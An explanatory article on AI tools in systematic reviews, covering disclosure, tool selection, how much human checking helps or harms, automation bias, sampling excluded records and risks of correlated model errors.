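Authors remain accountable for the content, methods and findings of their review, including the effects of any AI they use. They must declare their use of AI whenever it makes or suggests a judgement. This covers eligibility decisions, extracted data, risk-of-bias and GRADE ratings, and text that summarizes the strength of the evidence, but generally not help with spelling or grammar. They should report the tool's name, version and date of use, what they used it for, why they consider it sound enough for the review, its limitations, and any interest they have in it. Where practical, they should also publish their prompts and the outputs.

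The statement also requires human oversight, but it doesn't specify how many outputs a person must check. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng explains that review authors meet this expectation by meeting the others, and describes oversight as "the conscious decision and justification to use AI". Authors can therefore comply without checking every output. Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of a regularly updated review of public health measures against the effects of climate change, where a tool that performed well enough could make the abstract screening decisions itself, provided it flagged disagreements and people could audit every decision.

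Disclosures can leave readers unsure how much checking took place. For *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a review of vaccination in pregnancy against a respiratory virus, Claude Opus 4.8 helped prioritize records, check extracted data against the articles and run the statistics. The disclosure states that the human author reviewed all AI-assisted outputs and made every final decision. It doesn't state how many outputs the author changed, so readers can't distinguish a careful check that found few errors from a quick one that missed many. *PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a proposed reporting checklist based on 888 papers, would fill this gap by having authors report how many records or data fields AI, people or both processed, along with the errors, disagreements, corrections and audit results.

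### Deciding whether to use a tool

Before using a tool, RAISE asks reviewers to examine its purpose, the origin of its training and test data, the evidence of its performance, its usability, and its transparency and licensing. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* shows that Cochrane was still teaching these five areas in October 2026. The reviewers then make one of three decisions, for which Thomas and Hair give these criteria:

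| Decision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Proceed | Strong evidence supports this use, and the limitations are known and manageable |
| Proceed with mitigations | The tool is promising, but the evidence has gaps or the team must monitor moderate risks |
| Do not proceed | Evidence for this use is weak or missing, the tool is too opaque to assess, or the team can't reduce the risks enough |

According to Flemyng, all tools based on large language models currently belong in the middle row. Reasons to reject a tool altogether include outputs that no one can audit, performance claims based only on the developer's own studies, and terms that let the company train on users' content without an opt-out. The second reason would count against otto-SR because its developers ran the evaluation.

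For tools in the middle row, the mitigation is to verify the outputs or validate the tool within the review. Both usually rely on people to find the AI's errors, even though people may make more errors than the AI.

### When a less accurate checker helps

Suppose an AI gets 5% of extracted items wrong, a person working alone gets 11% wrong, and their errors are unrelated. Whether the person helps depends on what happens when the two answers differ.

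| Procedure | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Use the AI's answers without a check | 5% |
| Extract independently, and use the person's answer whenever the two differ | 11% |
| Extract independently, and settle differences from the source, correctly 90% of the time | 2% |

In the third row, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.11 = 0.55% of items, and we assume those errors remain. Exactly one is wrong on 14.9%, and a tenth of these disagreements end with the wrong answer, which adds 1.5%. Involving a less accurate person can therefore reduce errors, but giving that person the final word increases them.

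The calculation is different when the person only reads the AI's answers and corrects them, as in most verification. If the AI's error rate is *a*, the checker catches a share *d* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, then:

errors left = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)s

The students in Tang and colleagues' trial removed 31% to 39% of errors by cross-checking. Suppose a checker removes slightly more, 40%, but also makes 1% of the correct answers wrong.

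| AI's error rate | After the check |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 1.6% |

This check does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below about 2.4%. A procedure that improves one model's work could therefore damage the work of a more accurate successor. Requiring the checker to cite the passage that proves the AI wrong should reduce the number of correct answers that the checker makes wrong.

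Experiments on other tasks suggest that people often don't know when to overrule an AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It beat both when people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the better one when the AI outperformed people and in tasks that involved making decisions. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still do better than people alone. The experiments also varied widely in design, so the average doesn't predict the effect of having people check an AI-conducted systematic review.

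The study by Gartlehner and colleagues is the closest evidence from real reviews. However, it had no separate results for Claude's unchecked answers, so it can't show how many errors the verifiers removed or introduced.

### Automation bias

Checkers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Correcting an error in a review also takes extra effort, since accepting a number takes one click and disproving it may mean searching a long supplement.

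Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
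|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures don't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists. Other studies are more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine tested online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and three other studies of such experts found much weaker evidence of bias. Reviewers who care about the result may check more carefully than online workers do. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, so a team shouldn't assume its own checkers are immune.

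A team can measure how well a checker catches errors by planting some. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers tested a language model as a checker by planting 61 wrong entries in data that people had extracted. The errors were wrong dates, repeated answers, swapped rows and columns, and random text. The model caught two and cited page numbers as proof that some of the others were right. Newer models may do much better, but the test works for any checker, human or machine.

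Suppose a team plants 20 errors among an AI's extractions, and a checker finds 14 of them along with 35 real errors. The checker's estimated detection rate is 70%, so there were probably about 35 / 0.7 = 50 real errors, of which 15 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the detection rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so between 5 and 42 real errors may remain. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Afterwards, the team has to remove the six planted errors that the checker missed.

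### Different checks for different items

Facts, judgement items and choices of method can each go wrong in a different way, so they need different checks.

| Item | Example from the walking review | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Trial B's result for past-week pain | Spot checks against a linked passage in the source |
| Judgement item | Whether knowing their treatment changed participants' ratings | Several independent judges, each of whom records a reason |
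| Choice that could change the conclusion | Which pain scale to use, and whether to include Trial C | A protocol fixed in advance, and sensitivity analyses |

For facts, the AI should link every number to the sentence or table cell it came from. Like an adjudicator, the checker should read the source before looking at the AI's number. Links don't reveal results the AI left out, so some checks should start from the article and look for them.

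The checks should focus on the numbers with the most influence. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* proposes this for Quicker, an AI system that drafts guideline recommendations. Quicker extracted numbers with only about 72% precision, and its risk-of-bias ratings agreed poorly with those of guideline panels. Under the proposal, people would check a sample of borderline studies, the main results of influential trials, the risk-of-bias judgements, and whether each recommendation fits its evidence. In the walking review, a person should check everything about Trial B, which has two-thirds of the weight.

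On judgement items, a second opinion is useful only if it is independent. Two runs of the same model with the same instructions share whatever interpretation the model has learned. Macnamara (2026), in a commentary on AI data extraction, warns that repeatedly revising prompts may also reduce independence. If a team adjusts its prompt until the model's answers match the first reviewer's, later agreement between the two is partly a result of that adjustment.

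Judges' recorded reasons matter as much as their ratings because they help show why the judges disagree. If three judges split two to one on a trial's risk of bias, the team should report the split. If the minority's rating would change which trials the meta-analysis includes, the team should also rerun the analysis with that rating. Forcing a consensus or letting one model rate every trial would hide the disagreement from readers.

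### Disagreement as a guide to where to look

A disagreement between people and models can point to an error by either, or to an unclear rule. In *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) examined 108 disagreements from six software engineering reviews with just over 1,000 papers. This table groups the causes they found.

| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
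| The model misread the topic, or gave too much weight to a keyword or a side issue | 67 |
| The criteria or the abstract were unclear | 32 |
| Human error | 5 |
| The instructions combined the criteria incorrectly | 4 |

The researchers themselves decided whether people or the models were at fault. They counted an error as human only when someone revised a decision after reading the model's reasons, so the count of five is probably a minimum. In one of these cases, two people had missed a relevant study that both models kept.

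Nearly a third of the disagreements involved something unclear in the criteria or the abstract. In one review, a model classified Volvo Trucks as outside the "software industry", while the researcher counted any company that develops software. A written definition would settle this for every record. Mäntylä and colleagues therefore recommend defining terms and borderline cases before screening, testing each criterion separately, and concentrating human checks on records where the models' answers conflict or are uncertain. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how much these steps help.

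The same approach can improve quality checklists. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) used a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions for studies that group people by how their symptoms or behaviour change over time. One question asked whether a paper plotted the results for each statistical model. The AI models often answered yes if they found one plot, while the human expert required a plot for every model, so they agreed on only about 10% of papers. The AI models also accepted partial reporting on another question where the expert didn't, so the researchers split it into one question about the final statistical model and one about all the models tested.

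After the revision, Fleiss' kappa among five AI models and one human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the same set of papers. Clearer wording does not account for all of the rise, because van der Kuil and colleagues also removed several disputed questions, including the one about plots, and that alone would raise agreement. The kappa also mostly reflects agreement between AI models, since 10 of the 15 possible pairs of raters are pairs of models. Agreement between the expert and the best model, GPT-5 mini, rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but removing the disputed questions helped there too.

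Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person and one AI tool each extract the data, and a second person only compares the two extractions and settles the differences. This saves a full human extraction and keeps the first person's work independent of the AI.

Comparing a model's answers with a person's misses any error that both make, because the second person only settles answers that differ. The risk is greater if a team compares two models instead. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies. For participants' characteristics and details of the surgery, at least one model was correct in about 84% of fields. Neither was correct in the other 16%, so choosing between their answers could not have produced a correct one. Most of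 the errors were minor omissions, but where both models left out the same detail, comparing their answers would not have revealed the omission. The same limitation applies to accepting a screening decision whenever several models agree, the rule explored in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*.

Models can also learn the same misconceptions. Mäntylä and colleagues give the example of code review, in which programmers check one another's work. Studies show that it mostly finds problems that make code harder to maintain, but many people think it mainly catches faults in how software functions. Several models could learn this misconception from the same public forums and then exclude the same relevant papers.

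### How many excluded records to check

To find errors that everyone shares, the team has to check some items on which everyone agrees. For screening, this usually means rereading a random sample of excluded records, though such a sample provides less assurance than it appears to.

Suppose an AI excludes 10,000 records, and a person rereads 300 of them and finds no eligible study. If a share *p* of the excluded records were eligible, the chance of finding none would be:

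(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the sample is compatible with roughly 100 missed studies. When a sample contains no errors, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is approximately 3 divided by the sample size.

Whether 1% matters depends on how many studies the AI found. If it kept 50 eligible studies and missed 100, its sensitivity was only 33%. The next table gives the limits for larger samples, again assuming the person finds nothing. The calculation accounts for the finite number of records in the pile, so the first limit is slightly below 100.

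| Excluded records reread | Missed studies that remain possible | Lowest compatible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 28 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 8 | 86% |
| 6,400 | 2 | 96% |

The person would have to reread nearly two-thirds of the records the AI excluded to show by random sampling alone that it found at least 95% of the eligible studies. These figures are worst cases, and the AI could have missed no studies at all. They also assume that the person recognizes every eligible study. Flemyng et al. put the risk that a single screener wrongly excludes a relevant study at 13%. At that rate, checking the 300 records is equivalent to checking only about 260 without error, which raises the first limit to about 115 missed studies.

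Rereading the records that models disagree on should find more missed studies per hour than rereading a random sample, but it can't replace the random sample. If the team rereads the 1,000 most doubtful exclusions, then randomly samples 300 of the other 9,000 and finds no missed studies in that sample, about 90 could still be among the 9,000. Stronger assurance has to come from elsewhere, such as the tool's record in similar reviews, or a search of the reference lists of included trials and earlier reviews for studies the AI should have kept.

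### Many reviews from one model

If five human teams review a question and one of them misreads the largest trial, readers can tell from the conflicting results that something is wrong. This works only if the teams' errors are largely independent.

Suppose five teams review the same trial, and each has an independent 10% chance of misreading it. The chance that all five misread it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so if one review is wrong, another will almost certainly contradict it. But if all five teams rely on the same model, which has a 10% chance of misreading the trial and makes the same mistake each time, the chance that all five are wrong is 10%. The reviews would then agree on the error, and readers may take their agreement as confirmation.

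The same problem arises on items that require judgement, even when there is no error. Human teams have different conventions on missing data or unblinded trials, and readers can see from the spread of their conclusions how much those conventions matter. A single widely used model would apply one convention everywhere, so the question would look more settled than it is. Small random differences between runs wouldn't reveal the disagreement, because they would vary around the same interpretation.

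Using models from several developers would help, although they may have been trained on much of the same text. A stronger safeguard is to have people review some important questions without AI and compare their results with the AI's. Publishing the extracted data for each trial would let others compare the reviews entry by entry.

### Choosing criteria to get an answer

A sponsor can influence a review without falsifying anything, by choosing among defensible criteria. In the invented drug example, 14 of the 48 reasonable analyses found a significant benefit. A team that picked one analysis at random in advance would have a 29% chance of reporting a benefit, while a sponsor that ran all 48 and published the most favourable result would be certain to report one.

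Review teams could always rerun calculations quickly on data they had already extracted, but changing the eligibility criteria could mean months of new screening and extraction. AI removes much of that work, but it also weakens the protection that a registered protocol provides. When a review took a year, a protocol registered at the start was reasonable evidence that the team hadn't yet seen the results. A sponsor that can complete a review in two days could try several sets of criteria in private, then register the one that gave the answer it wanted.

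The dispute over US vaccine policy shows how much can depend on how officials read the evidence. The New Republic reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the statement "Vaccines do not cause autism" was "not supported by science". The article's writer asked Elicit, an AI research tool, whether vaccines cause autism and got the answer that studies had "consistently found no association". Rephrasing the question several times didn't change the answer. Days later, on January 5, 2026, the government narrowed its routine recommendations for several childhood vaccines. The article contains no evidence that officials used AI or steered a review to reach that decision.

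An official who wanted to cast doubt on a vaccine could do so without evidence of harm, by setting criteria so strict that almost no study qualifies. The review would then conclude that the evidence is insufficient, even if every step were accurate and fully documented. Checking the AI's extractions wouldn't expose this, because the problem lies in the question and the criteria. People with no stake in the answer should therefore set or approve the criteria, and the review should report how the result changes under other reasonable criteria.

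If a sponsor publishes its search results and extracted data, critics can use the same tools to rerun the review with different criteria in days and show whether the conclusion holds. Readers may still struggle to tell which of many competing reviews to trust. The *Guide to Using AI in Literature Searching and Screening for Evidence Syntheses*, from the Norwegian research institute NINA, warns that "mass production" of low-quality reviews could reduce decision-makers' trust in systematic reviews generally.

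### The cost of too much checking

Every check takes time, and doctors and governments make decisions while they wait. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by the time they appeared, according to The New Republic. Thomas, one of the leaders of RAISE, argues that the field needs to use AI more widely because timely, affordable reviews are becoming harder to produce. Without a new review, readers often have only an old one or none at all, and either may be more misleading than a new review with a few errors.

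Full human checking is also impossible for some projects. Macnamara discusses a study in which eight language models took less than an hour in total to extract hundreds of thousands of data points. The same work would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours, or over three years full-time. Accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable, so a sensible team would check the variables with low accuracy more heavily than those with high accuracy.

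In some reviews, AI adds a check that people would otherwise skip. Rapid reviews, which simplify some steps to save time, often have only one person screening abstracts. Flemyng et al. suggest AI as a second reviewer. If the person misses 13% of eligible studies, the AI misses 5%, and their misses are unrelated, both would miss only 0.65%. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, a statement from a Cochrane methods group, expects rapid review teams to adopt such tools sooner than others because they already trade some rigour for speed.

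The amount of checking should therefore depend on how the review will be used and how much harm an error could do. Flemyng et al. ask authors to consider who will use the review, how much risk of error those readers can tolerate, and what the team can do to reduce that risk.

Delay is a strong argument against rechecking everything, but a much weaker one against checking the few items that determine the result. The pooled estimate in the walking review depends on six numbers, the result and standard error from each of three trials, and a person could check them all in an afternoon. Looking for missed studies takes far longer. A team working on an urgent question could check the influential numbers, publish the review with a count of the excluded records it has reread so far, and then continue looking for missed studies.
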